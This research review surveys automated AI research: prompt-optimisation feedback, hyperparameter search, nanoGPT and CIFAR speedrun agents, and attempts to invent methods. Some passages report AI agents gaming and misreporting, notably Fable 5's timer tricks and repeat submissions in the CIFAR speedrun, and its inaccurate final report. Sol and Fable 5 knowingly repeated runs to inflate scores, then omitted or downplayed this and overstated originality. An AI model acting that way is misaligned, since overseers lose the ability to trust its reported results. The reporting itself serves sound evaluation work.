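In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the false-feedback test to prompts by giving the method a false answer key. Gradient descent on wrong answers teaches a network to give wrong answers, so if written criticism works like a gradient, the false key should make the prompt worse.

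They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic problems with made-up operators (Multistep Arithmetic). Each run revised the prompt ten times, looking at three questions each time. In the simpler version of the method, every new prompt replaced the old one. The other version wrote three new prompts at a time and kept the best only if it beat the old prompt on a separate set of questions.

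Wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of 12 comparisons, but the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Melcer and colleagues ran each of the simpler versions, which had no selection, 30 times. This gave them a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large drop of 0.8 standard deviations. They ran each version with selection only five times, which gave them a 12 per cent chance of detecting the same drop. A large loss is therefore unlikely without selection, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of wrong answers with selection.

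Melcer and colleagues found a similar result in a longer test, in which they revised prompts 100 times using the same 30 questions. A neural network trained this way would have memorised the answers it was given, right or wrong. The prompts did no better on these questions after ten passes than after one, and they never led to the wrong answers being reproduced.

Feedback still helped on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, where prompts revised with it did better than prompts that a model had tried to improve without seeing any questions. Melcer and colleagues think feedback mostly leads to general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which a model can write whether or not the answer key is right.

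In one of their best runs, a model acting as critic wrongly stated that a Web of Lies puzzle had a definite answer, and the revised prompt then included the false claim that these puzzles always have one. Accuracy rose anyway, because the model solving the puzzles usually answers "unknown" when it has stopped working on one it could have solved.

Which examples the model sees may matter more. In *STEVE* (2026), one round of feedback on questions the model got wrong improved a prompt considerably, while feedback on questions it got right sharply reduced accuracy.

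### Feedback that contains new facts

The best evidence that written feedback can reduce the number of trials needed comes from GEPA, another method for improving prompts. It runs a prompt on a few examples and shows a language model what happened, including any error messages and comments from the grader. The model then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA tests it more fully and adds it to a pool of prompts it can rewrite later.

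In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared their method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a model's weights using only the score of each attempt. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA scored higher on five of six tasks. The exception was a set of problems from AIME, the mathematics contest, on which GRPO scored 38 per cent and GEPA 32. Across all six tasks, GEPA averaged 54.9 per cent, compared with 48.9 for GRPO and 45.2 for the original prompts. On a test of following instructions, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts, about one thirty-fifth as many as GRPO had.

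A written account of what went wrong can contain much more information than a single score, so this advantage fits the earlier count of bits. But part of the advantage comes from selection. GEPA keeps any prompt that is the best on at least one example and picks parents from this varied pool. When Agrawal and colleagues made it always revise the top-scoring prompt instead, its average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

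TextGrad, a textual-gradient method, always revises the top-scoring prompt. In tests on GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained 6.1 points over six tasks, while GEPA gained 12.2. GEPA's lead may therefore come more from how it chooses which prompts to revise than from better criticism of them.

In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Zhan Shi (2026) added a control with no feedback. They ran 1,750 searches on nine tasks, mostly with GPT-4.1 mini. Every proposal revised the original prompt or program in some searches, and the best version so far in others. The table gives the share of new examples that the final version handled correctly on four of the tasks.

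| Task | No feedback | Four failures shown, revising the original | Four failures shown, revising the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting dates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Routing customer requests | 0% | 50% | 92.5% |
| Writing support replies | 5.6% | 29.4% | 98.1% |
| Writing code that reads durations | 63.3% | 56.2% | 96.3% |

The model could already convert dates, so feedback added nothing. It could not have produced the names of a company's six queues for customer requests without feedback, because the names appeared only there. This could also explain Melcer and colleagues' result, since a model that can already do a task gains little from an answer key, whether or not the answers are correct.

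Feedback can also make a model's revisions too narrow. On the duration task, revisions of the original were worse when the model received four failures than when it received no feedback, because it wrote code for the formats in those four examples and left out formats it would have handled without feedback.

Revising the best version made the largest difference, only partly because of selection. The model also sees which examples the current version still gets wrong, and this set changes as the model fixes errors. In that sense, the remaining errors indicate what to change next. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar results on five of the tasks.

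The model also has to write down what it learns. On a task with 12 categories of banking questions, GEPA scored 66.4 per cent and Yang and Zhan Shi's simpler method scored 37.2. GEPA instructs the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. Adding a similar one-sentence instruction to the simpler method raised its score to 85.6 per cent. On another task, where the prompt already contained every label, the extra sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 59.2 per cent.

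Each failure in these experiments came with the right answer or the grading rules, whereas research on training recipes provides only a score.

### Working out a direction from scores

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of improving the small language model that Karpathy's autoresearch tunes. Each method had three runs, each with 24 hours of training time and five minutes per trial. Eight methods could change only 14 settings, such as the network's depth and the sizes of its training steps. The ninth was an agent that could edit the training code freely. The score was again bits per byte, where lower is better, and it started at about 0.991.

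CMA-ES comes closest of the classical methods to reconstructing a gradient. It stores a best guess for the settings, an overall step size, and a table called the covariance matrix, which records how much to vary each setting and which settings to vary together. It draws candidates at random around the best guess, tests them, and moves the guess towards the average of the best-scoring candidates.

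CMA-ES then updates the table so that later candidates vary more along directions that have worked. If the good candidates often combined a deeper network with a smaller batch of data, it starts changing those two settings together. It also takes longer steps when successive moves point the same way and shorter ones when they cancel out.

On a stretched bowl, CMA-ES gradually spreads its candidates along the shallow direction and bunches them along the steep one. The search then progresses almost as if the bowl were round. Learning the bowl's shape takes many trials, because describing it for 13 numerical settings requires a table with 91 separate numbers, and CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores.

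TPE, another classical method, divides past trials into good and bad ones. It then proposes settings that are common among the good trials and rare among the bad.

Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid called Centaur. On 30 per cent of trials, a language model receives CMA-ES's best guess, step size and table, along with the five best trials and the 20 most recent. It can replace the candidate CMA-ES was going to test. CMA-ES updates from the result either way.

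Many combinations of settings need more than the 80 gigabytes of memory available to each method, and those trials crash. All the language models in this table except Claude and Gemini are versions of Qwen3.5, an open model.

| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
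| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, which uses Qwen 27B to predict scores | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen 27B choosing the 14 settings directly | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9910 | 19% |

*AutoScientists* (2026) reports that this score varies randomly by about 0.0007 between otherwise identical runs, so smaller differences mean little. The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 trailed TPE by only 0.0002, which is effectively a tie, though Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent fell short. A tie is still unimpressive for the agent, because it could rewrite the whole program while TPE could only adjust 14 settings.

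The crashes are better evidence of whether a method learned from its own history. CMA-ES and TPE crashed far less often than random search, because they learned which settings to avoid. LLAMBO had a record of every earlier crash and still crashed in 48 per cent of its trials, a failure much like that of the code-evolution systems that kept restoring lines they had deleted. (A second version of LLAMBO crashed 61 per cent of the time, but it hid failed trials from the part that predicts scores.)

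When Qwen 27B chose the settings directly, it avoided crashes by making only small changes between trials. Its average change was about 1/24 the size of random search's, and its final score was barely better than its starting score.

The code-editing agents with stronger models rarely crashed, but this does not show that they learned from their trials. They may have known from the start that a deeper network needs more memory. A crash rate that fell during the run would be better evidence of learning.

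It is also unclear what the language model adds to Centaur. In a run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model chose 32 per cent of the trials and produced 25 per cent of the improvements, so its candidates succeeded no more often than those from CMA-ES. Some of its changes used knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. In one successful trial, it replaced a batch size of 133,143 with 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. But when Qwen 27B chose 80 per cent of the trials, the average score worsened to 0.9902.

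### Later tests with stronger models

Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, ran the closest later test, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On some problems they disguised the task by renaming the variables and moving the best point. On these problems, LLAMBO and Centaur, both with Opus 4.8, did much worse than standard Bayesian optimisation and sometimes worse than random sampling. Without a description of the task, the language model could not tell from the scores which direction to search in.

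When LLAMBO had a description, it started well and then levelled off. On one simulated chemical reaction, it ended 39 points short of the best possible yield, compared with 64 for random sampling and 1.3 for Bayesian optimisation, which had no description. An agent that could use both its own knowledge and Bayesian optimisation software got within 0.5 points of the best yield.

Centaur did not repeat its earlier success. It did worse than random sampling on two of three tasks that involved tuning neural networks.

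Brunzema and colleagues also tested their agent without the optimisation software, giving it only a command line. The agent began by spreading its trials out and then improvised, adjusting one setting at a time, fitting curved surfaces to nearby results, and occasionally writing its own Bayesian optimiser in Python. On some standard test problems it also recognised the disguised function from its training, which made the search easier. On new problems with 12 or 16 settings, it did clearly worse than the agent with the software.

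Even so, this agent could get a direction from scores alone, because a fitted surface has a slope. A language model that cannot see a pattern in a list of results may still be able to write a program that finds one.

A statistical model of past results also seems to help when the search is over code. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used one to guide a language model's changes to the autoresearch program. From the same starting point, this reduced the loss about 2.4 times as much as letting the language model reflect on its results without the statistical model.

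A system can appear to learn from experimental results when it only had a good starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared a language model with classical methods for tuning models on tabular data. The language model's early lead came from the default settings it started with. Classical search from the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then overtook the language model.

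How an agent stores its results also affects how well it performs. In *LabBook* (2026), a language model keeps short notes, which it rewrites as it goes, and can look up details in a full log. With this system, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.945 on a geometry problem after 30 experiments. It scored 0.889 when it saw every earlier program and result at once, and about 0.633 when it made each proposal independently.

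A long history can also make agents too cautious. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), agents choosing biochemical experiments stuck to the data they already had, and only removing those data from their context fully stopped this. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a 2025 test that randomly shuffled the feedback agents received and found them insensitive to it. These were different agents, but together the results suggest that some agents pay more attention to which experiments they have done than to how those experiments turned out.

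### Searching among research ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models more freedom. The models proposed research ideas in words, and an automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. One task was to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights through further training, and the other was to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

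Each round of the search produced 50 ideas for the first task or 80 for the second. After the first round, some prompts gave the model ideas that had beaten the starting recipe, with instructions to generate variants that combined their strengths. Other prompts gave it a random sample of earlier ideas, with instructions to generate something completely different. The share of variants grew as the search went on.

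Within ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy on the reasoning task from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the training time on the other task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry in a public contest took 2.1 minutes.

Guided search also beat independent sampling when Si and colleagues compared them using GPT-5 on the training-speed task, with up to 240 ideas for each method. This shows that earlier results helped, but not that GPT-5 worked out a direction from them. Guided search may have won just by building on successful ideas. A false-feedback test would separate the two explanations.

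Most of the new ideas made results worse. GPT-5's proposals for new algorithms on this task had an average loss of 3.894, much worse than the starting recipe's 3.255, although the best of them reached 3.170. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet 4.5 got its best result by finding that a simpler form of the training algorithm worked better and then carefully tuning the settings around it.

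### Training the proposer on its results

Si and colleagues also used experimental results to train the proposer itself. They trained Qwen3 30B by reinforcement learning, rewarding each idea according to how well it performed. This training uses a real gradient, but with respect to the proposer's weights rather than the recipe. Following that gradient makes ideas like the successful ones more likely, but it doesn't reveal how the score would respond to a change the proposer has never tried.

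The average idea improved. On the reasoning task, average accuracy rose from 25.3 to 34.3 per cent over 40 rounds, counting failed experiments as zero, though this was still well below the starting recipe's 48.0 per cent. But the best score in each round showed no upward trend on either task. On the training-speed task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end.

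The reward design helps to explain this. On the training-speed task, an idea earned 1 divided by its loss, or zero if the experiment failed. A safe idea that matches the starting recipe's loss of 3.255 earns 0.307 every time. Suppose an ambitious idea would lower the loss to 3.14 but works only one time in ten. It earns 0.318 when it works but averages 0.032, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the safe idea. A researcher who can test 128 ideas and keep the best should prefer ambitious ones, because at least one would almost certainly work.

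Researchers have since tried to avoid this problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) also trains the proposer during the search, but defines a discovery as a result that beats the best one known. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity, because rewarding only high scores can concentrate the search on designs that already work. On two mathematical problems, its programs stayed more varied than those from the earlier method, though variety is useful only if it eventually leads to better results.

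Lin and colleagues did this kind of training with fewer real experiments by rewarding their proposer mainly for predicted results. As with the improvement that Si and colleagues found, the proposer's average idea was better than GPT-6 Sol's, but its best idea was not necessarily better.

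## How gains accumulate in week-long autonomous runs

Most of the searches described so far lasted hours or a few hundred trials. Over a week or more, progress also depends on whether one gain makes the next easier or harder to find. The best evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People have competed in it since May 2024, and AI agents have worked on it for days at a time.

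### Two contests and their records

In the original contest, entrants train a model with 124 million weights until its loss on held-back web text falls to 3.28. The fastest program on eight Nvidia H100 processors holds the record, and entrants can change almost any part of the training. This is the contest in which the best human entry was far ahead of Si and colleagues' language models. A newer version counts training steps instead of seconds. Its rules fix the architecture and the data, so entrants can change only the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), related settings such as the training schedule, and the starting weights. Entrants can use methods that slow each step without penalty if the model learns more per step.

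Each record in the original contest builds on the last, much as in autoresearch, but many people propose the changes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records in April 2026 with the help of an AI coding agent. Shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting or upgrading a library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it only about 1.5 times faster. METR also found that techniques imported directly from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, so early progress came mostly from catching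 up with published research.

This way of counting probably undervalues deep ideas. Muon, an optimiser later used to train much larger models, set the third record, and it gets credit only for the time that record saved. Several later records adjusted or extended Muon, but their gains are counted separately.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents came from four specialist teams, and their changes each cut the time by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. METR rated none of the changes as deep, but noted that they look much like a random sample of recent human records. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

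For a long time the contest was a good example of small gains adding up. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 74 consecutive records, starting in January 2025, that together cut the time from 214 seconds to 68. They saved about 1.5 per cent each on average, and none more than 8.1 per cent. Then one entry that combined several changes cut the time by 41 per cent, to 39.9 seconds, and in October 2026 Brunborg reduced it to 6.7 seconds.

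Brunborg noticed that language models learn little from passages they have seen only a few times, and that the computers' ordinary processors sat mostly idle while the graphics processors trained the model. He used the idle processors to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model takes the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. This idea made training about six times faster, a larger speedup than all the other records since January 2025 combined. A search that only adjusted the existing program's settings probably could not have found it.

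### Agents that could read other people's entries

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents had trouble reproducing known speedrun records even when given hints about how the records were achieved. A year later, agents were setting new records.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes two weeks of work on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, carried out about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

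Both agents could read the entries that people were publishing, and relied on them. The Claude agent's record combined several methods from recent human entries with its own careful tuning. In a separate test, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

The agents were good at adding methods to the program but rarely tried removing any. Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time, and in the last round the Claude agent also retuned some settings. This saved about 20 steps, a third of the Claude agent's lead over the human record, because some of the components had been hurting performance.

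The agents also gave up on some methods too early. When they tried a new optimiser, they sometimes kept basic settings, such as the size of the updates, that had suited the old one. Prime Intellect suspects this is why the agents dropped an optimiser called SOAP in the first round. A form of SOAP later became part of both agents' best programs.

### The same contest without the internet

In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale and without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 attempts by 18 models, each with eight processors. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew a better one existed. By then, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. This table draws on the full results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

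| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap to human record closed | Length of best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

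Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is partly due to time. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead, less than the roughly 54 steps that typically separate two attempts by the same model at that point. Prime Intellect usually made at least three attempts with each model and continued only the most promising, so the table shows good attempts rather than typical ones. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the next week or so, about an eighth of its initial rate.

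GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it had access to other people's entries, but reached only 3,234 without them. In May it also had far more time and computing power, and occasional help from people, so the entries can't account for the whole difference. The result still fits Prime Intellect's finding that the agents needed human records to keep improving.

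A model without internet access can still use what it remembers from training. When METR started agents from an old speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements and named some that people had made after that record. In August, some models may have known more recent optimiser research than others.

None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ones mostly found the same ideas. According to Prime Intellect, the models differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted their experiments.

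### Telling a gain from luck

An agent could claim a record only if its recipe's average loss over eight training runs was below 3.27859, under the target of 3.28. Each run used a fixed seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. A recipe with a true loss of exactly 3.28 would pass about one time in a thousand, which implies that the loss of single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

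Many useful changes have smaller effects than that. Suppose a change really lowers the loss by 0.001. If an agent trains the old and new recipes once each on different seeds, the new one will look worse about 29 per cent of the time. To make the gain twice as large as the uncertainty in the measurement, the agent would need about 14 runs of each recipe.

Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of this noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself, and most of the best results came from these attempts. In 42, it also discovered that repeating the same recipe on the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because the processors do not always perform calculations in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so the agent can compare two recipes more precisely by training both on the same seed.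 If repeat runs varied only a quarter as much as runs on different seeds, and the seed affected both recipes equally, one run of each recipe would give as precise a comparison as 14 runs of each on different seeds.

Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after a bad result on one seed. The better ones used three seeds for borderline results and ran eight only when a change looked good enough. This improves selection by getting more information from each trial. It doesn't require a theory of why a change works, so a search that proposed its changes blindly would benefit too.

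### Changes that help only together

Even a careful comparison can reject a useful change, because the change's effect depends on the rest of the training recipe. In this invented example, one change makes weight updates larger and the other caps the largest updates.

| Recipe | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Current recipe | 3,000 |
| With larger updates | 3,020 |
| With a cap | 3,010 |
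| With both | 2,960 |

Larger updates alone make training unstable, and the cap alone slows learning. With both, the model learns faster and the cap prevents the instability. A search that tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements rejects the larger updates and then the cap, so it never finds the recipe that needs 2,960 steps. More precise measurements wouldn't help, because each change on its own makes the current recipe worse.

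When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and some of the pairs worked. The better models also retested old failures after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to an optimiser setting it had already tuned, and one of Fable 5's late retests saved 31 steps. A new change can also make an old one unnecessary. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new form of normalisation had made them useless.

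A blind search could retest and pair rejected changes by brute force. Forty rejected changes make 780 pairs, and retesting 50 failures after each of ten improvements would take 500 trials. An agent that understands why the larger updates failed would first try them with a cap. Retesting and pairing are therefore evidence of inference only if the agent picks a few likely candidates and they succeed more often than random ones would. Prime Intellect's account doesn't report that success rate, though each test of a pair required a full training run, so Fable 5 can have tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

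### Finding out why a change failed

The clearest cases of reasoning about causes come from failures that turned out to be bugs. Grok 4.5 twice lost the benefit of row normalisation, a useful method, because its own code scaled the numbers wrongly, and it treated the bad results as evidence against the method.

Kimi K3 had a similar failure with SOAP, the optimiser that the agents had dropped in May. Its first attempt gave a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for its usual recipe. Kimi K3 then wrote a tiny artificial problem, on which the same code also did badly. The updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they barely reduced the loss. The cause was a running average that the code carried over incorrectly whenever SOAP changed its coordinates. After Kimi K3 fixed this, the loss in real training fell to 3.57. It then dropped SOAP because even the corrected version was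 worse than the usual recipe.

A search that uses only the score would have recorded 4.79 and gone on to the next attempt. Kimi K3 got much more information from the same failure by analyzing what could have caused it. Written feedback helped the prompt-improving methods in the same way.

Reasoning of this kind can also suggest the wrong direction for a change, and in one case only an experiment revealed the error. Muon uses an approximate calculation to make each update about equally strong in every direction. Kimi K3 worked out new coefficients that in theory made the strengths almost perfectly equal, but in training they gave a slightly higher loss than the standard ones.

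Human contributors seem to use both methods. One of the two contributors METR interviewed in 2026 mostly looks for oddities in a model's weights and errors, then forms a hypothesis about them. But a contributor also tried about 30 ideas in a three-day stretch that ended in a record, and only one worked. That is close to the 1 in 35 success rate of Karpathy's agent, though the successful idea was a new attention mechanism that cut training time by 3.1 per cent.

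### What a one per cent gain costs

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with people by cost, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person on a larger one. The measure assumes that an agent finds some gains cheaply but runs out of ideas sooner than a person does.

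METR estimated that making the speedrun program 1 per cent faster takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend on model use and experiments. The models started from a record of 85.56 seconds.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the program, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the final versions again. Both had selected lucky results, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a total gain of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, with a gain of about 1 per cent. These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1 per cent gain costs when a person does the work. If it were $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

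The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, which mostly differed in a few settings. This part of its work looks like ordinary selection. But GPT-5.5 arrived at the maintainer's favourite of its changes by diagnosis, examining how long each training step took and then rewriting the code that loads the data.

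METR's estimates for human contributors are also relevant to the complexity brake. Before January 2025, when most improvements came from published research, a 1 per cent gain cost about $200. Once contributors had to rely more on their own ideas, it cost about $2,500. The cost then stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, even though the program was becoming more complicated. The contributors said their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer, and that these changes had roughly cancelled out.

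That is mild evidence against the idea that gains get steadily harder to achieve, but the hours are rough estimates based on two interviews and a language model's guesses about how long each change took. METR also doubts that the number of hours per 1 per cent gain would stay constant over a wider range. A few months later, a single idea from Brunborg cut the time by 83 per cent, so the average hours per 1 per cent may be a poor guide to the largest gains.

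### The CIFAR speedrun and its loopholes

CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs common in architecture search, has its own speedrun, in which the aim is to train a network to 94 per cent accuracy on one processor as quickly as possible. The record was 1.98 seconds when Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts to beat it without internet access.

Only Fable 5 succeeded, by training on shrunken photographs first, which takes less computation, and moving to full size later. This cut the time by 7.6 per cent, to 1.828 seconds. The technique is common in contests with larger photographs, but no published CIFAR entry had used it. Four of Fable 5's five attempts included some form of it. Random edits would almost never produce such a coordinated change, so what Fable 5 had learned from related work must have guided the search. Opus 4.8 proposed the same idea in one attempt but never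 tested it, on the mistaken assumption that an existing program already worked that way.

The automatic timer recorded a 22 per cent improvement for Fable 5, but a later audit removed most of it. Much of the apparent gain came from reward hacking. Fable 5 prepared the training data before the clock started. It made the program wait for 60 seconds to let the processor cool down and run faster. It also submitted the same program repeatedly to try to get a faster machine.

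Submitting the same program repeatedly is almost pure selection for luck, because the copies don't differ in any way that matters. In one attempt, Fable 5 spent about 60 rounds on this, starting just after it received an automatic message to keep improving. Its notes distinguished these tricks from "genuine" speed-ups, so it had some understanding of what had caused its better scores. But its final report on that attempt got the causes wrong, listing among its own improvements several parts of the record-holding program it had been given at the start.

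## Research problems without a score to improve

Gradient descent and selection both need a measure of success, such as a loss or a score. In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose the problem and supplied the score, such as validation loss or the total radius of 26 circles. In much of AI research, the hard part is choosing a question and working out what evidence would answer it, and sometimes the answer is a kind of method that nobody has tried. Agents have mostly done badly at this kind of work, although in mathematics they have solved famous problems with almost no outside feedback along the way.

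### Tuning a method or changing it

Agents often stay close to the method they start with, even when replacing it would earn a higher score. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research programs, each with a different training algorithm, and four hours on one processor to improve each algorithm. During that time, agents could test their ideas only on a substitute for the final score that took less compute. To get the final score, the researchers ran each agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

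The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts did worse than the original algorithm. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learns, only things like settings and model size, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed something deeper, such as the objective or the rule for updating the weights, and averaged 0.226. When agents reasoned for longer, the share of deeper changes rose from 8 to 64 per cent, so they could apparently have made such changes more often than they did. But longer reasoning probably also produces better code, so the higher scores may not be entirely due to the deeper changes.

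*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether AI agents can invent machine-learning methods. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent can rewrite one part of a machine-learning system while the rest stays fixed. The agent sees complete code for at least three strong human methods and must propose a new one that works in several settings. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. Because different methods do best on different measures, the best human methods averaged 42.6 rather than 50. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 with its first proposals and 36.0 after up to three tests of each.

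An agent could have roughly matched the human score by resubmitting the best method it had code for, so trying to invent something made the average result worse.

Lyu and colleagues also tried instructions that asked for engineering improvements instead of a new method. The weaker models did better with these instructions, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well either way. Only the weaker models' results therefore clearly support the common view that agents can tune but not invent. Experts who examined the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Few components were actually new, and those usually came without a reason why they should help, which makes them close to blind variation.

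More search didn't make up for this. Drawing more independent samples and running more rounds of experiments often raised the best score on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, scores stayed below the best human method's. When Lyu and colleagues hid one of the settings from OpenEvolve, its programs held steady or improved on the visible settings but got worse on the hidden one.

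Somewhat newer models also rely mostly on known techniques. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 36 tasks such as speeding up code for graphics processors. They used language models to judge each model's best solution to each task, and only three of the 252 solutions were rated as novel approaches. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose experiments, found no invention among about 1,600 experiments from its most successful runs, including experiments that failed.

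These counts are hard to interpret without a human count for the same tasks. The tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* rewarded better results rather than novelty, and a sensible engineer would also start with known techniques. But inventions became much more common among the later records in the nanoGPT speedrun, so people seem able to invent new techniques once they run out of published ones.

### Rediscovering a hidden method

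Researchers can also test invention by setting a problem that people have already solved by inventing something, and hiding their solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The hidden invention was SDPO, a method for training language models. Its developers published it in January 2026, too late for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 to have learned about it in training.

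Standard reinforcement learning gives a model one reward per attempt, even when an error message explains what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, which turns that written feedback into a much denser training signal, so each attempt gives more direction for improvement. The model looks at its attempt again with the feedback in view, and training then makes it more likely to choose the words it favored on that second look, even without the feedback.

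Epoch AI asked each model for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave it 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI compared results at similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved only 2 per cent, effectively no improvement, according to Owen's full report (2026), also called *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*.

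Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs only in the hope of a luckier result. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention. Both write-ups also overstated the originality of the methods, judging by the models' own reasoning.

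Not having the idea explains only part of the gap. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

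Agents in the speedrun made a similar mistake when they dropped SOAP too early. Giving up after a few failures hurts an inventor even more, because no published results show that a new method is worth debugging.

The test covers only one invention, and Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Many human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours and no hint would probably also fail to match it.

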